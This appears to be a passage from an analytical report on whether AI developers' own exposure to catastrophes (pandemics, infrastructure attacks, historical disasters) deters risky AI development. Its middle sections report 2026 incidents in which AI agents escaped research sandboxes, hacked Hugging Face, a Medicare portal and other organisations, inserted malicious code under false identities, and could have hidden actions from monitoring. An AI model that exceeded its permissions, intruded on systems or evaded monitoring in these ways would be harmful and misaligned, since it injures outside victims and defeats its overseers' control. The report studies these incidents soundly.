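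The "high" rating for developers' exposure would also be wrong if the AI favoured the people who built it, either because training had left it with some loyalty to the company or because they had struck a bargain with it. Their exposure would then be low, and they might gain a lot. (If they were giving the orders, the event would be a seizure of power instead.) But the developers have by assumption lost control of the system, so they would have little reason to count on its loyalty, and "high" is a fair rating for a developer who understands this. A developer who wrongly expected special treatment would be just as exposed but would see less reason to be careful, so premise 2 would fail.

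### What AI researchers worry about

The best-known survey question about AI catastrophe combines extinction with a loss of power that people could survive, so the answers don't estimate the chance that developers would die. It asks for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The question comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest edition in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

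AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern particular scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that makes false information easier to spread, and 77% did so for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and growing inequality. Only 46% were that concerned about very powerful AI with badly set goals. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives similar figures for 2023, with 86% for misinformation, 79% for manipulation, 73% for authoritarian misuse and 71% for inequality.

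So more researchers are seriously concerned about harms that could spare or enrich developers than about the scenario most likely to kill developers. They don't necessarily consider those harms worse. Someone might be very concerned about false information because it is already spreading and almost certain to continue, without expecting it to become a catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. Portfolio reports that in a survey of this size, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher can name a different main concern and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

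The AI Impacts sample also has limits. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people invited by mistake. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Frontier AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to, so the survey probably reached too few of their staff. It is therefore better evidence of the wider field's worries than of developers' worries.

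Other experts have similar concerns. The 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations worried about lost jobs, weaker democracies, and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. In the MIT and Queensland study, experts thought that cost-effective precautions would lower every risk, but that five risks would still each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" among those five. The study's bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, since losses of more than $100 billion, such as those from Hurricane Katrina, were enough.

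## Engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure: how exposed developers are

Engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure can both begin with an outsider misusing an AI system that works as its makers intended. Developers have more to fear from a pandemic, because a virus can spread wherever people travel, including to a developer's home, while a blackout affects only the area its grid serves. How much more they have to fear depends on the attack and on how the developer lives.

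### What decides exposure to a pandemic

The more easily a virus spreads, the harder it is to avoid. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, nobody starts out immune or takes precautions. The virus eventually reaches about 80% of the population if each early patient infects two others, and more than 99% if each infects five. People can lower their own risk by staying at home, but with a very contagious virus they have to isolate themselves nearly perfectly, since one visit from a plumber may infect them even after months of care.

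Isolation also has to start before developers are exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Both cities have large international airports, so a virus from another continent could arrive before anyone had identified it. If people can spread it before they feel ill, developers may catch it before they hear about it.

Once the outbreak is public, most developers have an advantage, because researchers and executives can do much of their work from home. The technicians who repair data centres can't, and neither can the people who run power stations or deliver food. Remote work protected office staff in 2020 partly because these workers mostly kept working. It would protect office staff much less in a pandemic so deadly that those workers died or stayed at home.

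Money can buy frequent tests, private doctors, and perhaps early access to drugs and vaccines. But a new virus may have no effective drug or vaccine for months, and until then a billionaire can buy little except isolation, perhaps in a private shelter.

Family is harder to protect. Suppose a virus infects half the population and kills a tenth of those it infects, so that an unprotected person has a 5% chance of dying. An executive would be devastated by the death of any of 20 people, counting themselves and three others at home. If money cuts the risk for the four at home to 1% each, the chance that at least one of the 20 dies falls only from 64% to 58%. Protecting all 20 would cut it to 18%, but then 20 people would have to give up ordinary life for months. (The calculation treats the deaths as independent. Relatives infect one another, so deaths would cluster and all three percentages would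 be somewhat lower.)

This can change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, the exposed developer had an *L* of 200 and would take the risky step if *L* fell below 99. A developer who cares only about their own survival sees their risk fall from 5% to 1%, which lowers *L* to 40, so they take the step. For one who cares equally about all 20 people, the expected number of deaths falls only from 1 to 0.84, which leaves *L* at 168, so they don't take it. A pandemic is therefore a much stronger deterrent for someone with many close ties outside the household.

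The company itself might gain a little from a pandemic. Demand for online services rose in 2020, and people stuck at home might use chatbots more. If investigators traced the virus to the company's model, the company could expect lawsuits and perhaps a ban. But it could not pay more in damages than it owned, and investigators might never find out which model the attacker had used.

### What decides exposure to an attack on infrastructure

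With power, water, hospitals and payments, location matters most, because a distant attack may not affect developers at all. If the attack does hit the developer's own region, the likely effects are roughly these:

| Target | Harm to developers and their families | Harm to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Dark or cold homes, until they start a generator or leave | Data centres stop when backup fuel runs out |
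| Water | Shortage or illness, until they buy water or leave | Data centres that use water for cooling may have to slow down |
| Hospitals | Serious in an emergency, otherwise avoidable by travelling | Little, apart from lost hospital customers |
| Payments | Delayed purchases, though most savings should survive | Customers can't pay, and neither can the company |

Backup supplies and a car remove much of the personal danger, but in an emergency such as a stroke, even a rich patient may not have time to reach another hospital.

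A company can't leave so easily. Data centres usually have backup generators, but these need fuel, and the largest sites use a lot of electricity. A company with its own gas-fired power station depends on the gas supply instead. An attack near a big data centre could therefore interrupt service to customers worldwide, unless the company had spare capacity elsewhere.

An attack that hits only customers costs the company much less. If a country supplies 1% of a company's revenue and an attack stops that revenue for three months, the company loses about 0.25% of a year's revenue, even though the attack might kill thousands of people in that country.

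These examples assume a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the victims. A hostile state might choose AI companies, but a criminal who wants a ransom may prefer a hospital with weak security. An indiscriminate attack hits anyone with the weakness it exploits. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. OpenAI's agents found it while testing the defences of the company's own research systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A criminal who exploited such a flaw everywhere at once could hit banks, hospitals and AI companies.

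Shared fate seems to have worked in this case. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version that protects OpenAI and everyone else who installs it. A contagious virus spreads indiscriminately, whoever the attacker wanted to hurt, so developers have the same selfish reason to help prevent its release, but they have much less reason of that kind to help prevent a targeted attack on a foreign water company.

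Attacks can bring AI companies business. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, advises organisations to adopt AI for defence because AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from days to hours. A wave of AI-assisted attacks would therefore raise demand for AI, though the company whose model made the attacks easier wouldn't necessarily get the sales. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

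### How real the two dangers are now

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The researchers offered 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

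Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

The evidence on partial progress was more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and completed one task about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models made frequent technical mistakes, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

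AI from mid-2025 probably helped beginners modestly, but it did not turn many of them into competent virologists. The result may not hold for the stronger models of 2026. It is also little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the beginners lacked and might benefit more from a model's advice.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They acted before anyone was hurt, as the shared-fate argument predicts, but conscience or fear of regulation would explain their caution equally well.

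The evidence that AI can break into computer networks is stronger. Bengio and colleagues note that, according to AI companies' own analyses, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a danger threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave models internet access with their cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 actions outside their permitted limits in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to influence the person in charge. The institute found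 no evidence of resulting harm.

The direct evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks is much better than the evidence for AI-assisted pandemics, though breaking into office computers is still a long way from shutting down a power grid. Developers are also less exposed to cyberattacks than to pandemics.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost OpenAI and Anthropic

Several intrusions in 2026 give some idea of how harm to outsiders also affects developers. They were safety failures rather than misuse, but the victims of both are outsiders.

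*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in the July attack, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said that its own customers' data, products and services were unaffected. But the agents had got out by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's own research systems, which gave the company a direct reason to worry.

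*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the disruption to OpenAI's work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also gave Astra's possible hacking ability as a reason for the pause, so the attack doesn't account for all of it. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

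Despite these measures, there was another escape in September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, The Straits Times reports. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

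Anthropic found its own cases when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. A supplier had misconfigured a test environment, which let Claude models reach the internet and break into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

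Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The Russian news report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) says the company also paused its riskiest training environments for several weeks, and that some were still out of use at the end of August.

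On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer, six-week delay to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking by its latest frontier model. Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes delayed training. The summer's intrusions probably contributed to the decision, but Anthropic had disclosed them four months earlier, so other worries may have mattered more. Anthropic also called for federal pauses in AI training. These would make its rivals wait too, so it would lose less ground by being cautious in the kind of race that Shulman describes.

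As far as is known, the Australian incident did little damage, but it caused a strong political reaction. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, then wrote to a general government email address on 10 September. A few days after the intrusion became public, OpenAI postponed a new model for safety reasons. But it was also dealing with the September escape, so the Australian case may have had little to do with the delay.

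OpenAI apologised to a parliamentary inquiry that had begun in August, before the Medicare intrusion became public. The inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

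Most of these costs may fall on future offenders. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that Albanese presented compulsory incident reporting as settled, although the review asked the government only to "consider" it. Australian police had opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that Albanese called the hack minor and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for it.

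### Were these costs large?

These intrusions look small financially beside what OpenAI's investors gained. In November investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the March round and expected to raise up to $20 billion in the new one. Even after subtracting both sums, the company's value rose by about $256 billion over a period that included all of the intrusions.

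The rise in valuation might have been larger without the intrusions. OpenAI had wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, and investors also lowered their estimates for Anthropic. But Hindustan Times attributes the lower expectations to heavy spending on infrastructure and possible new obstacles to building data centres after the American midterm elections. The intrusions may have made politicians more hostile to AI, but nobody has shown how much of the fall in expectations was due to the intrusions.

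The sacrifice looks larger when measured in time. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and Anthropic's latest delay alone is six weeks. If Shulman is right that a company a few months behind may have to sell at a loss, a six-week delay is serious. A delay does less harm when rivals stop too, and OpenAI kept part of its work going during both pauses. The delays and pauses were enough to change how the companies train and test models, but nowhere near enough to make building those models unprofitable.

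The companies may still have lost more than their victims, since the known damage was modest. Externalities usually hurt others more than those who cause them, so this reversal gives some support to Shah's hope that developers will learn from small failures before they face a fatal one. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", so its response probably aimed to prevent worse incidents, including ones that might hurt OpenAI itself. The September escape shows that it had not learned enough by then.

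A company would probably lose less if an outsider misused its model. The attacker would take much of the blame, and the company would have less reason to stop training, because none of its own agents would have escaped. Even after the Hugging Face attack, some of the blame went to the AI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of an AI acting on its own "takes some of the heat off the company", in WTOP News's paraphrase.

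A company may also face no consequences for an intrusion if it never looks for intrusions or doesn't disclose them. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare intrusion, and both companies told the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

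## Whether wealth and rank protected people in past pandemics, famines and wars

An earlier example assumed that money could cut an executive's risk of dying in a pandemic from 5% to 1%. Past disasters suggest that this overstates the protection money gives. Richer people usually survived more often, but in pandemics where researchers have measured the difference in death rates, it was closer to twofold than fivefold. In some wars and revolutions, high rank made death more likely.

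Most of this evidence compares the risks of rich and poor, but a developer's exposure depends on the absolute risk. If a disease kills half of the poor and a quarter of the rich, the rich are half as likely to die but still have good reason to fear it.

### Plague

The Black Death reached Europe in late 1347 and killed between 30% and 60% of the population in about five years. Few records link the victims to their incomes, so researchers study skeletons instead. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* describes earlier work on East Smithfield, a London cemetery for plague victims. That work found that older adults were more likely to die than younger ones, as were people of any age whose bones or teeth showed signs of earlier ill health, such as short stature or damaged enamel. *A Heavy Issue*, a study of body size in London, also links shorter and lighter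 bodies to death from plague, but notes that plague pits hold more healthy people than one would expect.

Poverty might explain part of this, because hungry children often grow into short adults. But the economic historian Guido Alfani points out in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* that this kind of frailty depended much more on age than on status. *Frailty or resilience?* adds that people also differ in ways that skeletons don't reveal, which makes it hard to compare the risks of two groups. It is therefore still unclear how much high rank helped people in the Black Death, as *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death* acknowledges.

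The evidence is better for later plagues. Family trees of European nobles show that their deaths typically rose to one and a half to two times the usual number in a plague year, compared with five or six times in London's great plagues. The comparison exaggerates the nobles' advantage, because they lived all over Europe and an outbreak in one country adds little to a continental total. Families that plague wiped out were also less likely to leave a family tree. Still, Alfani takes the nobles' lower death rate as indirect support for the view that, from the fifteenth century, plague increasingly became a disease of the poor.

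Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2016), in *Living standards and plague in London, 1560–1665*, used records of 930,000 burials to trace this change in London. The plagues of 1563, 1603, 1625 and 1665 were about equally severe for the city as a whole, but the toll in the wealthier central parishes fell markedly over time. In 1563 those parishes had the city's largest increase in deaths, to 6.3 times their usual rate, according to an article published by CEPR, a network of economists. Tax records show that well-off Londoners lived throughout the city in the 1580s. By the 1630s they had gathered in the centre, which then suffered much less than the suburbs.

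Better housing could explain this, but so could flight. A family that left for the country and died there would not appear in its London parish's burials, so the figures may overstate how many of the rich survived. Flight also made things worse for those who stayed, because poor Londoners relied on their rich neighbours for charity. The British magazine Prospect quotes the playwright Thomas Dekker's complaint that people who fled to save themselves "in that flight undo others".

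The advantage was smaller in seventeenth-century Italy. *The sex-selective impact of the Black Death and recurring plagues* (Curtis and Roosen, 2017) describes the last great Italian plagues as killing rich and poor alike. Alfani thinks the rich still did somewhat better because of where they lived, but that the worst outbreaks killed much of the elite as well. Plague killed close to 20% of the members of Venice's Great Council in 1630 and 40% of Genoa's councillors in 1656–57. Northern Italy as a whole lost 30–35% of its people in the epidemic that struck Venice, so the Venetian councillors probably did better than average.

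The most detailed records come from Carmagnola, a town of about 7,600 people near Turin that lost roughly a quarter of them in 1630. *Pandemics and socio-economic status* (Alfani, Bonetti and Fochesato, 2023) combined lists of the dead and of the plague hospital's patients with a tax record that sorted households by income. It found no clear difference in overall mortality between the town's rich and poor. Among the 677 hospital patients analysed, the poorest had the lowest death rate, about 26%, compared with 39% for patients from the three richest tax classes.

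Rich families may have used their influence to avoid the hospital. When a rich household in one part of the town sent several people, the last arrived on average almost 19 days after the first. For the poorest households, the gap was about four days. Some rich patients may therefore have arrived late and already very ill. Poor patients got regular food in the hospital and probably more space than at home.

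Only 57 of these patients were in the poorest class, so a few more deaths would have changed the result. The town also expelled beggars when plague threatened, and many probably died where nobody counted them. Rank also brought duties. Carmagnola put its two richest citizens in charge of its plague defences, and one of them died along with his wife and two servants.

### Influenza and COVID-19

Plague is rare today, and influenza may be a better guide to what a new respiratory virus would do. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg, 2021) combined 46 estimates from 35 studies of the 1918 and 2009 pandemics. The odds of a bad outcome, such as infection, a hospital stay or death, were about 1.4 times as high for people of the lowest status as for those of the highest (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.7). If 1% of the highest-status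 group had such an outcome, about 1.4% of the lowest-status group would. The studies measured status in many ways, from education to damp housing, and their results varied a lot, so the average is only a rough guide.

The differences in 1918 deaths were of a similar size. *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* reports on several cities:

- In Oslo, Mamelund found that influenza mortality was 49% higher in a deprived social class than in an advantaged one.
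- In Chicago, mortality was 34% lower for each 10% rise in the share of a neighbourhood's residents who owned their homes. But it was also lower where more people were unemployed, which doesn't fit a simple link between poverty and death.
- American cities with the most illiterate residents had 21.3 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than those with the fewest.

The Chicago and American results compare places, so they can't show that the homeowners or literate people themselves survived. Pollution could also explain part of the pattern. *Lessons (Not) Learned* reports that deaths in Chicago clustered near industrial areas, especially in mainly Black or foreign-born neighbourhoods.

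Avoiding a disease early doesn't always help. Mamelund (2018, *1918 pandemic morbidity*) analysed a survey of 10,633 people in Bergen, Norway, whom nurses had visited during and after the pandemic. He used the number of rooms in a flat as a measure of wealth. The table gives the share who reported an influenza-like illness. The autumn and winter figures leave out most of those who had already been ill.

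| Wave | 1 room | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 4 or more rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1918 | 27% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Autumn 1918 | 15% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Winter 1919 | 11% | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| All three | 45% | 48% | 43% | 43% |

People in small flats fell ill more often in the summer, but people in the largest flats fell ill more often in the autumn, when the pandemic was deadliest. Mamelund suggests that richer families had been away on their summer holidays when the first wave arrived, and so had less immunity when the second came. By the end, the gap in illness rates between the two smaller and the two larger sizes of flat was only 3.9 percentage points.

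This is weak evidence about deaths, because only 72 people in the sample died, too few to compare rich and poor. The autumn difference could easily be due to chance. The individual answers are lost, so Mamelund couldn't adjust for age or check whether some one-room flats housed well-off single people. In the American cities that took similar surveys that autumn, the poor still fell ill more often.

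Something similar may have happened to Black Americans, though. According to *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States*, 1918 was the only year of the twentieth century in which they had lower influenza mortality than white Americans. One hypothesis, which nobody has properly tested, is that their crowded living conditions had exposed more of them to the milder early waves.

The gap was wider in the first weeks of COVID-19. According to the Office for National Statistics, the most deprived tenth of areas in England had 55.1 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people between 1 March and 17 April 2020, after adjusting for age, compared with 25.3 in the least deprived tenth. The virus created only part of this gap, because poorer places have higher mortality in normal times, and deaths from all causes, including COVID-19, were also 88% higher in the most deprived areas. Occupation mattered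 too, since few cleaners, for example, could work from home. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed 66.3 per 100,000 men in jobs such as cleaning and labouring in England and Wales, compared with 31.4 per 100,000 among all men of working age. Alfani and colleagues note that researchers often find that poverty overlaps with ethnicity, and that the link between poverty and COVID-19 deaths is strongest in countries where access to health care is unequal.

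### Very deadly diseases, and diseases that arrive unnoticed

A deadlier disease does not always close the gap between rich and poor. London's four great plagues were about equally severe, yet the richer parishes did better over time. Mamelund and colleagues found no difference between the 1918 and 2009 pandemics in the size of the gap, although the 1918 virus killed far more people. A few studies that compared the worst hospital cases with other patients found no significant link with status, though Mamelund and colleagues had expected status to matter more for more severe outcomes. Status may help people avoid infection or hospitalization more than it helps them once they are in hospital.

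The Italian plagues suggest that the advantage of wealth and rank can still shrink when enough people die. When a third of a region dies, servants and officials bring the disease into rich households, and there may be nobody left to nurse the sick or deliver food. These cases are too few to prove this, and war was also spreading the plague through northern Italy.

There is even less evidence about diseases that spread unnoticed. In early 2020, COVID-19 spread through Ischgl, an Austrian ski resort, before the authorities closed it, and tourists carried the virus home to several countries. At that point, being able to afford a skiing holiday raised a person's risk of infection.

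Even when wealth or rank still gives people a relative advantage, it may not lower their risk by much. In those seven weeks, COVID-19 killed about one in 4,000 people in England's least deprived areas, about half the rate in the most deprived areas. Plague killed a fifth of the Venetian councillors, perhaps two-thirds of the rate among other people in northern Italy.

### Famine

Wealth protects people most clearly in famines, because the rich can usually keep buying food after prices have doubled. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, which can happen even when food is plentiful. A farmer can eat what he grows, but a fisherman who sells his catch to buy rice can starve if rice becomes too expensive relative to fish, even if he still has his boat and nets.

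Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, and Sen about 3 million. By his calculation, Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending and hoarding drove up prices, and the price of rice in Calcutta more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943. Farm labourers, fishermen and transport workers became destitute far more often than peasants who grew their own rice. Many industrial workers in Calcutta could buy subsidised food, and most of the city's residents survived.

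Critics have disputed Sen's supply figures, partly because a fungus had damaged the rice crop. If they are right, Bengal had less food than he thought, but who could pay for it still mattered. A harder problem is that people in the data are grouped by occupation and destitution, not by income and death. Many victims also died of diseases such as malaria and cholera, so some of the difference may reflect living conditions and medical care.

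Famine can also kill people who have enough to eat, by spreading disease. Kelly and Ó Gráda, in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, used inheritance records to follow deaths in England from the mid-thirteenth century, and found that bad harvests strongly affected mortality at every level, from unfree tenants to the nobility. The nobles presumably had food, so they may have caught infections spread by hungry people travelling in search of work or charity. The link between harvests and deaths was much weaker by 1650, even though real wages were falling. It lasted another century in London, where wages were higher. In both places it disappeared when systematic poor relief began, which suggests that government aid helped end it, although other changes at the time could have contributed.

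Money becomes less useful when there is hardly anything to buy. During the siege of Leningrad in the winter of 1941, the lowest bread ration fell to 125 grams a day, and people traded jewellery and pianos for a little food. Rank still protected people, but through the state rather than the market. A post in the Communist Party, which had its own supplies, could be more useful than savings.

### Wars and revolutions

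In medieval Europe, noblemen were expected to fight, and before about 1550 around 30% of them died in battle. Historians can estimate this from exact dates of death, because when far more nobles died on one day than chance would produce, there was probably a battle. The method can mistake plague deaths for battle deaths, but it finds far fewer violent deaths among women, as one would expect. After 1550, the share of noblemen killed in battle fell below 5%. Armies came to rely on artillery and professional infantry, and nobles could increasingly keep their rank while giving orders from behind the lines.

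In the First World War, about 17% of the British army's officers died, compared with about 12% of its other ranks. Junior officers led attacks on foot, while staff officers faced much less danger, so higher-ranking officers were generally safer. These death rates cover only people who served. Army doctors rejected many poor men as unfit, and the government kept miners and other essential workers at home, so men from rich families were more likely to serve. The comparison within the army may therefore understate the danger of being upper class.

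Other countries let men buy their way out of military service. Under the Union draft in the American Civil War, a man could hire a substitute or, until 1864, pay $300, which was close to a labourer's yearly wage. Of about 207,000 drafted men, only about 46,000 served in person. Poorer men also benefited, because towns, employers and political clubs often paid for them.

Revolutions can make wealth dangerous, because the people with weapons may target the rich. During the Terror of 1793–94 in France, nobles were about 1% of the population but about 8% of the roughly 17,000 people whom courts sentenced to death. Most of those executed were workers and peasants. Thousands more, mostly ordinary people, died without trial or in the civil war in the west, so the court figures overstate nobles' share of everyone killed.

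Many nobles survived by leaving France early, but they often lost everything else, because the state confiscated the property of people who fled and made it a capital crime for them to return. Exposure to a catastrophe includes the risk of losing wealth and influence as well as the risk of death.

In Cambodia there was much less chance to leave. The Khmer Rouge emptied the cities within days of taking power in 1975 and treated educated people as enemies. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that about a quarter of the people from the cities died, compared with about 15% of those already living in the countryside under Khmer Rouge control. Not all of these deaths were deliberate killings, as city people also got less food and had to do farm work they weren't used to. Either way, the education and property that would have protected them a few years earlier now put them in danger.

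### The conditions under which status protects

In these cases, wealth and rank helped most when four conditions held.

- **Warning.** Rich Londoners could leave because they knew that plague had come. Skiers in Ischgl had no such notice.
- **Mobility.** There has to be somewhere safer to go, and a way to get there before the roads or borders close. Carmagnola's guards turned away travellers from infected places, whatever their rank.
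- **Working markets.** Money protected people in Calcutta because shops still sold rice. It was worth much less in Leningrad.
- **An intact state.** Someone has to keep order and protect property. A government can do this for everyone, or it can turn on the rich, as in France and Cambodia.

Even then, status protects only people who use it to stay away from the danger. The medieval knight and the British lieutenant had status, but their positions put them in danger. The same could be true of an executive who has to stay at work to deal with a crisis.

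Suppose a disaster kills 50% of unprotected people, but only 5% of rich people if all four conditions hold. If each condition has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 41%, and a rich person's overall risk of death is about 32%, closer to 50% than to 5%. The conditions tend to fail together, however, because markets and transport break down when a state collapses. If they always held or failed together, the risk would be 14%. Either risk would frighten most people, so a developer who considers only the case where a protective plan works will badly underestimate *L*.

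Government help can also improve how the poor fare. Alfani and colleagues think that the poor of Carmagnola did well partly because the hospital fed them and gave them room. They add that fear of cholera in the nineteenth century gave governments a crucial reason to improve living conditions in poor city districts. This is a rare historical case of something like shared fate. Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, and Alfani reports that it hit the poor much harder. The richer classes seem to have wanted it stopped even though they were less exposed, although some reformers surely cared about the poor for their own sake.

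### What carries over to disasters without precedent

The safest inference from these cases is that distance helps people who move away in time, and that money helps as long as others accept it. There is no reason to think this would change in an AI catastrophe.

The size of the advantage is much harder to carry over to an AI catastrophe. If wealth only halved a developer's risk of dying, roughly as it did in the first weeks of COVID-19, the exposed developer would still have an *L* of 100, just enough to refrain. By contrast, the fivefold cut assumed earlier made the risky step worth taking. The decision therefore depends on the size of the cut, which we can't determine from history. The rich people in these studies were mostly town councillors, residents of better districts or families with large flats. Hardly any had the resources of a technology billionaire, who can buy things that did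 not exist in 1630, such as a private shelter.

A noble who owned land and stored grain could live off them when trade stopped, whereas a founder's fortune is mostly shares, which have value only while markets and courts function. The founder could therefore be safer than past elites in a moderate disaster but no safer, or even poorer, in a total one.

Surviving records may make wealth and rank look more protective than they were. Burial registers and tax lists survive mainly from places where a church or government kept working and an intact state could protect people. Where those institutions collapsed, often nobody counted the dead. Economics Observatory, a website on which economists explain research, warns against generalising from single episodes such as the Black Death when judging how pandemics affect inequality. The same caution applies when judging whether status helped people survive.

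Some possible AI disasters also lack any close precedent. An attacker could release an engineered virus in several cities at once, leaving no safe direction to flee. A hostile AI might search for survivors, which no plague could do. The nearest historical comparison is a revolutionary government hunting its enemies, and wealth often put people in more danger from such a government. If the public blamed AI companies for a disaster that people survived, their founders might also become targets, as French nobles did in 1793, rather than escape harm as Londoners with country houses could.

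## Shelters, second homes and other private protection

A private shelter reduces a founder's losses in a disaster only if it works. But founders decide how much risk to take before anyone knows whether it will, so their decisions depend on how well they expect it to work.

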